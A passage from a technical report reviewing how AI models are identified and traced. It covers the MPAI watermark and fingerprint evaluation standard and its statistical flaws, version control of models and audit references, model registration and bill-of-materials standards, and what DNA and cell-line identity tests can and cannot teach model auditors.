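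Even the corrected rate is imprecise when the test includes few unmarked networks. A detector that flags none of 10 unmarked networks could still have a false match rate as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). MPAI asks testers to report 95% confidence limits for the computing resources used, but only averages for the detection errors.

The decoder's error rate has a similar problem. The standard averages the share of wrong symbols over all the networks, including unmarked ones, which have no payload to read. If the tester compares what the decoder reads from an unmarked network with some payload, about half of the bits will be wrong by chance. With nine marked networks and one unmarked network, a perfect decoder would then have an average error of 5%.

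### Testing a fingerprint

To test a fingerprinting method, the tester computes and stores the fingerprints of a set of networks. The tester then modifies the networks, computes their fingerprints again and checks whether the matching software matches each one to its original.

Every network in this test has an original in the database, so a false positive can only be a match to the wrong original. The standard doesn't require a trial with networks from outside the database. A program that always returned the closest match, however poor, could therefore score perfectly and still wrongly report an original for every independently trained network.

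In NNW-TEC, MPAI lists "unicity" (uniqueness), the ability to give different networks different fingerprints, as one of the three main properties of a fingerprinting method. But it evaluates fingerprints only on their robustness and the computing resources they need.

### Three ways to mark a network

MPAI evaluates three technologies in NNW-TEC. They differ mainly in where they put the mark.

In **No-Constraint Traceability (NCT)**, the owner picks some of the network's weights at random and keeps an encoded list of their positions as the secret key. To watermark the network, the owner replaces those weights with other values. To fingerprint it, the owner only records the existing values. In both cases, a tester reads the weights at the same positions in the suspect network and computes their correlation with the recorded values. The tester reports a match if the correlation is significant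 at the 5% level.

**Regularization Term Watermarking (RTW)** adds a penalty during training. The owner chooses a layer, averages its weights along one dimension to get a list W, and generates a secret matrix X with one column for each bit of the payload. To read bit j, the owner multiplies W by column j, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number yⱼ between 0 and 1. A positive sum gives a yⱼ above one half, which counts as a 1. During training, the penalty

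L = −Σ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

pushes each yⱼ towards the intended bit bⱼ. (The formula printed in NNW-TEC lacks the minus sign, without which the training would push every bit the wrong way.)

Suppose W is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and the two columns are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The sums are 0.9 and −0.5, which give 0.71 and 0.38, so the owner reads the bits 1 and 0. If the payload is 1 and 1, the second bit adds 0.97 to the penalty and the first only 0.34. Further training will then mainly raise the second sum above zero. In practice, the developer multiplies the penalty by a small factor λ so that the network still learns its main task.

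In **Trigger-Based Watermarking (TBW)**, the owner trains the network on a small, secret set of trigger images that are unrelated to its task and have arbitrary labels. In MPAI's example, an unmarked network labels one such image "frog" with 10% confidence, while the marked network labels it "truck" with 97% confidence. The test reports a match if the suspect network gives the chosen label for more than 40% of the trigger images.

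Only TBW works through an interface, because it requires just the network's answers, whereas NCT and RTW require the weights.

### Results for the three technologies

MPAI tested robustness on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The table shows the results for VGG16. The ranges for NCT cover marks inserted at four points in training. The rise in error is the increase in the share of pictures the network gets wrong after the modification.

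| Modification | NCT: correlation | NCT: rise in error | RTW: wrong bits | RTW: rise in error | TBW: triggers recognised | TBW: rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 0.998–0.999 | 1% | 0% | 1.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 4 bits | 0.990–0.994 | 734–841% | 0% | 9.4% | 99% | 10% |
| 2 bits | 0.880–0.883 | 734–841% | 0% | 765% | 12% | 683% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 0.998–0.999 | 9–12% | 0% | 10.9% | 93% | 15% |
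| 90% of weights pruned | 0.998–0.999 | 730–841% | 0% | 763% | 14% | 682% |

At 4 bits, a tester can still detect the NCT mark almost perfectly, but the network no longer works. If a network that misclassifies 9.6% of pictures began guessing at random among ten classes, its error would reach 90%, a rise of about 841%. MPAI concludes that the marks of all three technologies remain readable until the network's performance drops. This helps an owner, because a copier can't remove the mark by rounding or pruning without ruining the network. However, a network that guesses at random isn't worth stealing, so the results at 6 bits and at 50% pruning are more relevant to real disputes than those at 4 or 2 bits.

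The collapse at 4 bits may be a side effect of the NCT mark, since VGG16 loses little accuracy at 4 bits when it carries either of the other two marks. The noise results suggest that the NCT mark gives some weights extreme values. When MPAI added noise with the same spread as the weights, the correlation stayed between 0.996 and 0.998, whereas for ordinary weights it would have fallen to about 0.71. This implies that the marked values were spread 11 to 16 times as widely as the ordinary ones. They would stretch the range that the 16 levels of a 4-bit format have to cover, so most ordinary weights would round to the same few values. In ResNet8, marks inserted late in training were only about twice as widely spread as the other weights, and 4-bit rounding raised the error by at most 41%.

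A copier could therefore attack NCT by searching VGG16 for unusually large weights and shrinking them, which is not among the standard's modifications. The results also don't carry over to fingerprinting, where the recorded values are ordinary weights. If those weights follow a bell curve, pruning 90% of them would reduce the correlation to roughly 0.66, still far above chance but well below the 0.998 in the table.

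All three marks survived the fine-tuning test, but the test was mild. MPAI continued training for up to ten epochs, and the networks' error changed by at most 0.1%. A copier who adapts a network to a new task would change it much more, as Meta changed Llama 2 by training it further on code.

Marking a network can also damage it. NCT changed the error of VGG16 by between 0 and 14%, depending on when the owner inserted the mark and how many weights it replaced. Replacing 16,144 weights late in the training of ResNet8, a much smaller network, changed the error by 175% according to the detailed results, or 192% according to the summary. At the settings used in the robustness tests, the change was 2 to 5% for RTW and 7% for TBW. MPAI reports these changes without a plus or minus sign, so readers can't tell whether a small change made the network better or worse.

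NCT needs no extra training. RTW lengthened training by about 17% and TBW by 63%.

Some of MPAI's conclusions don't match its figures. MPAI says testers could retrieve the TBW mark at every noise level, but at the highest level the two networks recognised only 8% and 9% of the triggers, about what guessing would give. The same is true at 2 bits, where both recognised 12%. MPAI also says the tester read every RTW payload without error, but at the lowest value of λ, 14% of the bits were wrong in VGG16 and 25% in ResNet8. In the pruning results for VGG16, MPAI evidently swapped the columns for recognised triggers and error; the table above corrects this.

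The most important omission is the number of false positives. Testers are supposed to count them under the traceability standard, but none of the result tables in NNW-TEC includes the count. MPAI doesn't give the length of the RTW payload either. An unmarked network would match an 8-bit payload by chance about once in 256 trials, but would practically never match a 256-bit payload.

### Searching a register of keys

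A 5% significance level may be acceptable for a single comparison, but not for a search. If an investigator tests a suspect network against a registry of NCT keys for 1,000 networks, about 50 will match by chance even if the suspect is unrelated to all of them.

A stricter threshold would largely solve this. MPAI's robustness tests used 512 marked weights, and the correlation between unrelated lists of that many values rarely exceeds 0.1. A threshold of about 0.17 would limit the chance of even one false match among 1,000 keys to 5%. The real marks had correlations above 0.6 in all of MPAI's noise, fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning tests, so they would still have been detected at that threshold.

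This calculation assumes that unrelated networks have unrelated weights. Two networks with the same architecture may both have large values in some layers and small ones in others, which could make their fingerprints correlate without any copying. As in the lineage tests, comparisons with independently trained networks would give a more reliable threshold.

MPAI's threshold for its overwriting test appears to be wrong. MPAI puts the 5% level at a correlation of 0.018, but for 512 values it is about 0.07 if the tester counts only positive correlations. About a third of unrelated networks would exceed 0.018 by chance. The 0.018 figure may be a misprint or refer to a larger number of weights.

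Overwriting also raises a problem that no threshold can solve. A copier can add a second NCT mark without damaging the first, because two random sets of 512 positions rarely overlap in a network with millions of weights. MPAI presents this as an advantage, since the network's architect, trainer and distributor could each add a mark. But in its list of requirements, MPAI describes overwriting as an attack that lets both parties claim ownership.

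The owner may be able to settle such a dispute by producing an earlier copy without the copier's mark. That doesn't work for fingerprints, because a copier who records the weights at 512 positions in a stolen network has a fingerprint that also matches the owner's original. The owner would need proof that they registered a fingerprint first, such as a signed and dated record. MPAI excludes cryptographic tools from NNW-TEC, so the evaluation doesn't cover this part of an ownership claim.

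### How far the results apply

All the networks in NNW-TEC process images. Besides the two classifiers, MPAI used one network that generates street scenes, one that enlarges pictures and one that labels the parts of a scene. It used these three only to measure how much the NCT mark affects performance. MPAI describes a news service written by generative AI as a possible application in its newsletter, but it has not published results for a language model.

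The standard's software and suggested equipment are also designed for small networks. The reference software in version 1.1 of MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) handles only image classification, though developers may adapt it to other tasks. The larger of the two suggested test machines has two graphics processors with 32 GB of memory, while a language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The lineage tests for language models are therefore better evidence about such models, even without a common standard.

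The list of modifications leaves out merging. A merge that contains half of a marked network would probably weaken an NCT mark without removing it, but MPAI's results don't show how much of each kind of mark would remain. The list also leaves out reordering the neurons. This would not disrupt TBW, but it would disrupt NCT and probably RTW, because both depend on the positions of the weights.

MPAI didn't report results for distillation, although it is on the list. NCT and RTW marks can't pass directly to a student that starts from new weights. A TBW mark might pass if the copier happened to train the student on similar images, but there is no particular reason to expect this. MPAI also announced overwriting tests for RTW and TBW but gave no results.

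The seven modifications show what happens when someone compresses or retrains a network, but none targets a particular method. A copier who has read NNW-TEC could design an attack on the mark itself. According to MPAI, the first watermarking standard assumed that the method was public and the key unknown during the evaluation. Since traceability V1.0, only the tester has to know the method. A company can therefore have a confidential method tested, but outsiders can't repeat the test to check the result.

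Independence is another concern. In its 2025 call for technologies, MPAI let everyone who submitted a proposal sit on the panel that evaluated the proposals, and it required non-members whose proposals were accepted to join MPAI. MPAI's project page lists only three people as developers of traceability V1.0. A department of Institut Polytechnique de Paris that is involved in MPAI's traceability work offers a watermark called TatouAI, which it says can track a model "without any constraint" (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2026). The phrase resembles NCT's name, but this doesn't establish that TatouAI and NCT are the same technology.

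MPAI says in traceability V1.0 that it doesn't independently verify the information in its standards or the suitability of the technologies they include. IEEE's adoption makes the procedure easier to cite in a contract, but it adds no test results. V1.1 doesn't define conformance for watermarks, because its conformance chapter refers to MPAI's standards for conversation and scene description instead. A vendor who says that a watermark "meets the IEEE standard" has therefore told a buyer very little, and the buyer should ask for the error rates, the modifications tested and the number of unmarked networks tested.

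## Version control of models, references and tests

A test's error rates are measured for one version of the test, on particular models and against a particular reference. A verdict such as "this service runs model X" also depends on the model, the reference and the test, which can change at different times. The developer may release new weights under an old name, an auditor may collect new reference answers from an unchanged model, and a standards body may revise the procedure. Any of these changes can reverse the verdict, so the model, the reference and the test each need their own version number.

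### What a repeatable test has to fix

Someone can repeat a test only if the original tester recorded:

- the edition of the specification, with any options the tester chose;
- the probe set, word for word, with the sampling settings and the number of repetitions;
- the reference, as a copy of the weights with its digest or as recorded outputs;
- the software that ran and scored the test, with version numbers;
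- the threshold for rejection;
- the dates on which the tester collected the reference and queried the service.

Suppose an auditor asks a developer's endpoint 1,000 times in March for a number from 1 to 10, and the model answers "7" 500 times. A reseller's service answers "7" 38 times in 100. The p-value is about 0.02, so the auditor rejects the reseller's claim at the 5% level. The auditor reports the question, the reseller's answers and the verdict, but deletes the reference answers.

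In September the reseller disputes the result, and another auditor repeats the test. The reseller again answers "7" 38 times in 100. But the developer has updated its model since March, and its endpoint now answers "7" 400 times in 1,000 instead of 500. The p-value is about 0.7, so the reseller passes. The new auditor needs the March answers to tell whether the original auditor made a mistake or the reference changed. They would show that the reference changed, because chance would produce such a large gap between the two counts less than once in 100,000 trials.

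Other omissions can have the same effect. If the report leaves out the threshold, a reader who assumes 1% will read the March result as a pass. If the reseller had also written the word "seven" 12 times, an edition of the test that counts spelled-out numbers would raise the reseller's total to 50, and the reseller would pass. A new version of the scoring software that converts words to digits would have the same result, even if the specification stayed the same.

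Later testers can do more with a copy of the weights than with recorded answers. Recorded answers take up very little space, but they are useful only for a test with the same questions and settings. With the weights, a tester can ask new questions years later, though the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes.

### Moving names and dated snapshots

Commercial interfaces often offer a model under both an alias and a dated name. An alias such as gpt-4o points to whichever version the provider currently chooses, while a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should always refer to the same version.

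Ristea and Mavroudis describe a similar arrangement in Git, a version control system. A Git branch is a name that moves to each new commit (a saved state of the files). A tag marks a fixed point such as a release, but someone can still move or delete it. A commit's hash is computed from its content, so it always identifies the same content. An alias resembles a branch, and a dated snapshot resembles a tag because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. Customers of a closed model have no equivalent of the commit hash.

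The system_fingerprint values that Ristea and Mavroudis collected suggest that the dated names refer to different sets of configurations. The alias gpt-4o and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, about 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name. However, no name stayed with one configuration for long. Even for the steadiest snapshot, the most common value appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

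This evidence may soon be unavailable. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

### Tying a finding to a configuration

In the same paper, from May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis define what keeps a finding attached to the system that someone tested. A *resolution* r takes an identifier i, such as a model name, to a configuration s, or to ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere. The configuration includes the weights and everything else that may materially affect the behaviour under test. A claim about i is *bound* in a context C, such as a period or a group of countries, if

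r(i; c) = s for every c in C, and s ≠ ⊥.

A claim is *unbound* if nobody can use the name it gives to identify the configuration that was tested, even though the claim may be true of that configuration. For example, suppose an auditor finds that a service refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the provider uses a stricter filter in Europe than in the United States. The finding can be bound if it covers only Europe but unbound if it covers both regions.

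The paper's measurements don't fully establish that claims about OpenAI's dated snapshots are unbound. Under the paper's definition, a resolution fails only if the configurations differ materially, and a new system_fingerprint value may reflect a trivial change. The measurements do show that system_fingerprint can't serve as a stable identifier, because an auditor who treated every new value as a new system would constantly have to start again.

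Findings about a model are hard to reuse if they aren't tied to a specific version. A researcher who can't replicate a published result can't tell whether the result was wrong or the model changed. A customer who gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure can't assume that findings about OpenAI's own service apply there. Regulators face the same problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

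They recommend attested hardware for audits and for comparisons between hosts, where a provider may have reason to hide a change. For research, they consider behavioural fingerprints good enough to warn that a model has changed. To catch providers that adapt to the questions, they propose a public set of probes that anyone can rerun and a private set that the auditor replaces periodically. If only the answers to the private probes change, the provider has probably tuned its service to the public set.

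Keeping probes private sacrifices some repeatability because outsiders can't rerun them. An auditor could recover most of it by publishing a cryptographic hash of each private set when first using it and releasing the questions after replacing them. Others could then check that the auditor hadn't changed the questions since publishing the hash.

### When the developer retires a closed model

If a developer withdraws an open model, copies of the weights survive elsewhere, and anyone with a trusted digest can confirm that a copy is genuine. If the developer retires a closed model, the endpoint stops responding and the name resolves to nothing (⊥). Every claim about that name is then unbound, however carefully someone tested the model. The developer may keep the weights, but outsiders can't query them.

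Suppose a customer suspects, a few months after such a retirement, that a reseller had been supplying a cheaper model all along. The customer has kept thousands of the reseller's answers to ordinary business questions, but nobody can ask the official model those questions any more. The customer therefore has no reference to compare the answers with, unless someone recorded the official model's answers while it was running.

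Recorded answers are also only as trustworthy as the person who recorded them, even if that person signed and dated the record. The developer could help by publishing a few thousand signed answers to a standard set of questions before closing the endpoint. This would cost very little, judging by what Miao and colleagues paid for their reference answers. Outsiders still could not test the retired model with new questions.

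### What standards bodies ask for

Most of the standards work on model versions concerns records. ISO/IEC's *Metamodel for AI model registration* (11179-36) would specify how to record metadata about AI models in a registry. The ballot on whether to start the project opened on 23 June 2026, so the standard does not exist yet. ISO/IEC's *Metamodel for model registration* (2023), an earlier part of the same series, mainly covers software engineering models, such as data models and process models.

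ISO/IEC project 25623, *Machine learning (ML) model description framework*, is slightly further along. It would set out what a machine learning model's documentation should contain throughout the model's life. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the joint committee on AI, asked for a ballot in October 2024, and ISO/IEC opened it that November. The project entered the work programme on 29 April 2025 and was still at that stage in May 2026.

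*AI Identification* (2026) criticises registration schemes in the European Union and China for resembling ordinary metadata collections. It proposes a registry that stores a hash of the weights with a readable identifier. When the weights change after deployment, a similarity measure, the Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance, would help decide whether the owner has to register the model again. The proposal includes no experiments. The measure compares byte patterns, so converting a model to another number format could look like a large change, while a new system prompt wouldn't be detected.

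### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. Two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, the required fields for an AI package include its version, supplier, release time, purpose and download location. A digest is not required, although the contents list of the ISO/IEC draft of SPDX 3.0 includes a verifiedUsing property and a vocabulary of hash algorithms. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licences, so a record can follow them and still give the user no way to check the weights.

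SPDX also shows why a contract should name the edition of a standard, since "an SPDX file" could mean a format with or without fields for AI models. Dublin Core notes that the ISO/IEC standard published in 2021 is SPDX 2.2.1, while the SPDX project released version 3.0.1 in December 2024. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended the 2021 standard to AI. ISO/IEC's new edition, *SPDX® Specification V3.0*, is still a draft, but SPDX had already released a candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026.

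CycloneDX is also a formal standard, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7. The format can record a model's lineage. For example, CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists version 0.9.0 of a "base-phoneme-model" as the ancestor of a speech model. An investigator can use such an entry to identify which two models to compare, but only a comparison of their weights could confirm it. The specification also provides for attestations and supporting evidence, so a supplier could attach the result of such a comparison.

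In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. These include the model's name, identifier, version, producer and lineage, as well as a hash value and the algorithm that produced it (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The SBOM has its own version number, so if its author corrects the entry for the parent model, for example, the SBOM's version changes but the model's does not.

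Some SBOM entries may be less informative than they look. Someone other than the model's producer may write the SBOM, and if they don't have access to the model file, they should enter "unknown" as the hash. A company that builds a product on a closed model would have to enter "unknown" for the product's most important component. The hash may also cover the weights, the model file or other files, so two correct SBOMs for the same model can contain different hashes. The timestamp may give the date of either the latest update or the official release.

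### Guidance on integrity and legal duties

Guidance on AI security comes closer to requiring evidence. In 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223. The requirements are voluntary, but developers who follow them must release cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available to others. They must also treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security testing, which checks for weaknesses but doesn't establish which model is running.

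The US standards institute NIST gives similar advice in SP 800-218A (2024), its guidance on secure development for generative AI. It recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for their models and that users verify a model's integrity before using it. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework is less specific. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the framework emphasizes traceability and documenting data, design, model development and outputs.

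The EU's AI Act is binding, but its provisions on versions concern documentation. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must document the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, include dated and signed test reports, and keep this documentation for ten years. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes a form with a field for evidence of authenticity. The form suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the files, but only the endpoint's address if it runs a service. An address has the same weakness as an alias, because the provider can change the model behind it.

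California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, is also binding. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". They argue that such laws assume an audit remains informative until the provider declares a change. A provider may consider an update too small to declare even though it would alter an auditor's result.

| Document | Record, digest or identity test? | Binding? |
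|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 11179-36 | Record | No; still a proposal |
| ISO/IEC 25623 | Record | No; in preparation |
| SPDX 3.0 | Record; digest optional | No, unless a contract requires it |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Record; digest and evidence optional | No, unless a contract requires it |
| G7 minimum elements | Record and digest, but "unknown" is allowed | No |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Record and digest | No |
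| NIST SP 800-218A | Digest or signature; users should verify it | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Record | No |
| EU AI Act | Record | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Record | Yes |

None of these documents requires a test to identify which model a remote service is running. Voluntary documents can still affect legal duties indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 list could help organisations meet certain obligations. A buyer can also make any of the formats binding by writing it into a contract.

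### How often should a test change?

Test maintainers have good reasons to revise their tests often. Providers can learn to recognise the questions and forward them to the real model, developers find new ways to compress and combine models, and old editions turn out to contain mistakes. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI already says on its page about the G7 list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that the list is likely to change as AI develops.

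But each revision makes results harder to compare. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) dates the first minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs to July 2021, a draft revision to August 2025 and the final revision to July 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the component's hash value among the new elements. A supplier whose SBOM met the 2021 minimum could therefore fall short in 2026 without changing anything. A reader can work out why from an appendix that summarises the changes since 2021.

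When a test that gives a verdict changes, auditors need results from both the old and new editions, as well as a list of changes. Suppose an auditor tests 100 services in 2026 and 20 fail. In 2027 the auditor uses a new edition on the same services and 30 fail. Either the services got worse or the new edition is more sensitive. If the auditor also runs the old edition in 2027 and only 15 services fail, the increase came from the new edition. The fall from 20 to 15 may mean the services improved, or some providers learned the old questions. A private set of questions would help the auditor decide which.

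Running both editions for one round is affordable when an audit costs less than a dollar, but it is more expensive for watermark tests that involve retraining many networks. The auditor should also run the new edition on any closed model that the developer is about to retire, since it will be impossible to do so later.

It probably makes sense for the auditor to replace the questions often and the decision rule rarely. New questions make it harder for providers to cheat. If the auditor recalibrates the test for each new set, the false accusation rate can stay the same. The test's power may still change, so the auditor has to measure it again with known substitute models.

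Readers could use a test's version number to see what kind of change to expect. The G7 agencies allow SBOM authors to use Semantic Versioning, a software convention in which the first of three numbers changes when a new release is incompatible with the old one. For a test, the first number could change whenever a revision might reverse an earlier verdict.

In a contract dispute, comparable results matter more than the latest test. A provider that agreed to one edition of a test can't fairly be held in breach for failing a more sensitive edition released later. The contract should therefore specify the edition, who keeps the reference and for how long, and what happens if the edition becomes useless, for example because its questions have leaked.

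## Biological identity tests and their stability assumptions

Forensic scientists use DNA to identify people, and cell biologists use it to check which cells they are growing. Both fields have standards that specify a fixed set of markers and are issued in dated editions. Model testers have borrowed much of the vocabulary, including "fingerprint", "family tree" and "DNA". The methods are harder to borrow because they depend on assumptions that hold well for people, less well for cultured cells and often badly for models.

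### How a DNA profile works

A short tandem repeat (STR) is a place in the genome where a short sequence, such as GATA, occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Each place a test examines is called a locus, and its variants are called alleles, usually named after their number of repeats. People inherit one copy of each locus from each parent, so someone might have alleles 10 and 11 at the locus D7S820. If both copies have the same length, the test shows a single allele.

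The laboratory makes many copies of the chosen loci, labels them with fluorescent dyes and sorts them by length. It also runs an allelic ladder, a mixture of fragments with known lengths, which shows how many repeats each length corresponds to. Two controls, one with known DNA and one with none, reveal misread alleles and contaminated chemicals. The resulting profile is a short list of numbers, two per locus, so a profile with 13 loci has 26 numbers and one with 20 loci has 40 (NIST, 2016).

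### A random match probability

Two unrelated people can share part of a profile by chance. *Impact of Additional STR Loci on Random Match Probability Calculations* (Butler, Hill and colleagues, 2011) reports allele frequencies in a sample of 361 people classed as Caucasian. At locus D1S1656, 7.9% of the copies were allele 14 and 14.8% were allele 15. A person can inherit the 14 from either parent and the 15 from the other, so the expected share of people with both is 2 × 0.079 × 0.148, or 2.3%.

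The probability that two unrelated people match at this locus, averaged over all combinations of alleles, is 0.0220. It is 0.0256 at the locus D18S51 and 0.0299 at FGA. Forensic scientists multiply these probabilities, which gives 0.000017, or about 1 in 59,000, for the three loci together. *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin* calls this the product rule and explains that it assumes unlinked loci and a randomly mating population. For the 13 loci that the FBI originally required, the product is 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 1.7 quadrillion. For the 20 loci it has required since 1 January 2017, the product is 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵.

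The FBI's index held nearly 16 million DNA profiles in 2016, which makes about 128 trillion pairs. If every profile had all 13 loci and came from a different, unrelated person, the expected number of chance matches among those pairs would be 0.08. But heat, sunlight and bacteria break DNA down, so crime laboratories often get incomplete profiles. A laboratory that starts with 20 loci can lose seven and still have 13, as many as a full profile used to contain.

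Extra loci also help identify relatives, which is much harder than recognising the same person. In simulations with 13 loci, Butler and colleagues' test for full siblings wrongly linked 2.7% of unrelated pairs and missed 3.3% of real siblings. The rates for half-siblings were 15.5% and 16.8%. Tests of model ancestry are more like these kinship tests than like the direct matching that produces the famous one-in-a-quadrillion figures.

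### A match score for cell lines

A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing, often for decades. If a few faster-growing cells get into the dish, they can replace the original ones without anybody noticing. The American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a cell bank, therefore developed ANSI/ATCC ASN-0002, a standard for identifying human cell lines.

Cultured cells gain and lose alleles, so biologists compare profiles by a score instead of requiring a perfect match. The Assay Guidance Manual, a free handbook for laboratories, describes three formulas. The best known is

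match = 2 × (shared alleles) / (alleles in the sample + alleles in the reference).

If the sample and the reference each have 26 alleles and share 22 of them, the score is 44/52, or 85%. The other two formulas divide the shared alleles by the number in the sample or by the number in the reference. All three agree when the profiles are equally long, but they can differ widely when one culture has lost alleles or contains a second cell line:

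| Case | Sample | Reference | Shared | Both profiles | Sample only | Reference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four alleles differ | 26 | 26 | 22 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Sample has lost four alleles | 22 | 26 | 22 | 92% | 100% | 85% |
| Sample contains a second cell line | 40 | 26 | 26 | 79% | 65% | 100% |

The manual recommends using all three formulas in such cases. A low score on the second formula and a perfect score on the third, as in the last row, suggest that the sample contains other cells as well as the reference cells.

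### What changed between editions

ATCC's *Authentication Of Human Cell Lines* (2022) is the third text of the standard. ATCC describes it as an editorial update of the 2021 revision, which made the substantive changes:

| Edition | STR loci | Amelogenin, the sex marker | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | Counts towards the score | 90% or more: most likely the same donor; 80–89%: likely |
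| 2021 | At least 13 | Doesn't count, but can reveal a mix-up | 80% or more: same donor; 70–79%: possible drift or mixture; below 70%: very unlikely |
| 2022 | As in 2021 | As in 2021 | As in 2021 |

Such changes can reverse a test's result. Suppose two samples from men each have 14 alleles at the eight loci and share 11. Their score without amelogenin is 11/14, or 79%. Both also have the X and Y forms of amelogenin, so counting it raises the score to 13/16, or 81%, which passes the 80% threshold.

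The 13 loci in the 2021 edition are the FBI's original 13. The FBI kept them all when it added seven more, so laboratories can still compare new profiles with old ones. *Developing criteria and data to determine best options* (Ge, Eisenberg and Budowle, 2012) evaluated an earlier plan that would have dropped the locus TPOX. TPOX distinguishes people less well than any other locus in Butler and colleagues' list, but without it, new profiles would have shared fewer loci with millions of stored ones.

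A score above 80% means that two cultures came from the same donor, but their cells may still behave differently. The Assay Guidance Manual cites two samples of the breast cancer line MCF-7, from one batch and only three passages apart (a passage is a transfer to a fresh dish). They matched at all eight loci but differed considerably in behaviour. In the terms used for models, an STR match is evidence of the *same ancestry* but not of the *same outputs*.

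### Six assumptions

DNA profiling of people works as well as it does because six things are at least approximately true:

- All samples carry the same markers.
- Selection has little effect on the markers.
- The markers change slowly and at a known rate.
- Inheritance follows fixed rules.
- The tester knows how common each variant is in the population.
- The subject can't rewrite its own markers.

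Human genomes share a common layout, so a laboratory can compare any two people at the same marker, such as D7S820. Positions in model weights correspond only within a family of fine-tunes, and only if nobody has reordered the neurons. A weight in row 5, column 7 of a Llama matrix has no counterpart in a model with a different architecture. Even when two models have the same shape, neurons in the same position have unrelated roles if developers trained the models separately. Across architectures, a test can compare only behaviour, and some models don't fit even a behavioural test. Bruckner's one-word questions, for example, exclude models that always reason before they answer.

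**Little selection.** The FBI official who managed the index told NIST that the chosen markers "don't tell you anything about how a person looks or behaves". Two people therefore don't acquire similar profiles by leading similar lives. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights because of their effect on its outputs, and developers who want the same abilities tend to use much of the same text. The number a model gives most often when asked for a random one may be the closest thing to a neutral marker, since developers have little reason to care whether it is 42 or 47. But that preference could come from the training text, in which case independently trained models may share it.

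**A known rate of change.** Ge and colleagues list mutation rate among the criteria for choosing loci. The review *PCR in Forensic Science* gives a rate of 0.64% for SE33, a locus outside the FBI's core 20, and describes it as high. At that rate, a parent passes on a changed allele about once in 156 times. Model weights have no comparable rate of change. Quantisation can change nearly every weight in minutes, while a checkpoint stored for ten years doesn't change. The distance between two models therefore doesn't show how many modifications separate them unless the tester knows what those modifications were.

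Paternity tests rely on a fixed rule of inheritance, that a child gets one allele at each locus from each parent. A man who has neither of the child's alleles at several loci isn't the father, however well the other loci match, though a mismatch at one locus could be a mutation. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, inherits all of its parent's weights and may then change any of them. A merge can take 10% of its weights from one parent and 90% from the other, and a distilled student may inherit no weights at all. Further training could produce any number of differences in the weights, so these differences can't strictly exclude a parent model the way mismatched loci can exclude a father.

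DNA identity tests rely on known allele frequencies. *Population data on the expanded CODIS core STR loci for eleven populations* (Moretti, Moreno and colleagues, 2016) reports these frequencies from samples of 79 to 263 people. The team also checked whether loci on the same chromosome were independent. Two of 48 comparisons had p-values below 5%, about as many as chance would produce. The Apache sample showed some departure from independence across the whole set of loci, but the team still recommended multiplying the probabilities for unrelated people.

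Using the wrong population's allele frequencies can greatly change a profile's calculated probability. Based on Butler and colleagues' frequencies, 2.3% of the Caucasian group and 8.1% of the African American group are expected to have alleles 14 and 15 together at D1S1656. Gittelson, Moretti and colleagues (2017), in *The factor of 10 in forensic DNA match probabilities*, found that using another population's frequencies changed a profile's probability by more than a factor of ten in about half of cases.

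Nobody has a comparable population of models to sample. Most public models belong to a few families, and each new release changes the mix. Model features also aren't independent. Suppose two unrelated models agree on the answer to a typical question 30% of the time. The product rule, which assumes independence, puts the probability that they agree on 20 questions at 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 30 billion. But if 1% of unrelated pairs learned from nearly the same text and agree on all 20, the true rate is about 1 in 100.

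DNA identification relies on markers that a suspect can't rewrite. Even if he learns which loci the FBI uses, he can't change their length throughout his body. By contrast, the owner of a copied model can reorder its neurons or train it further, and a provider can forward questions it recognises to the genuine model, as Lu and colleagues did when they tested CertClaim. Publishing the markers is therefore harmless in forensics but risky in a black-box audit.

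### Where biology fails too

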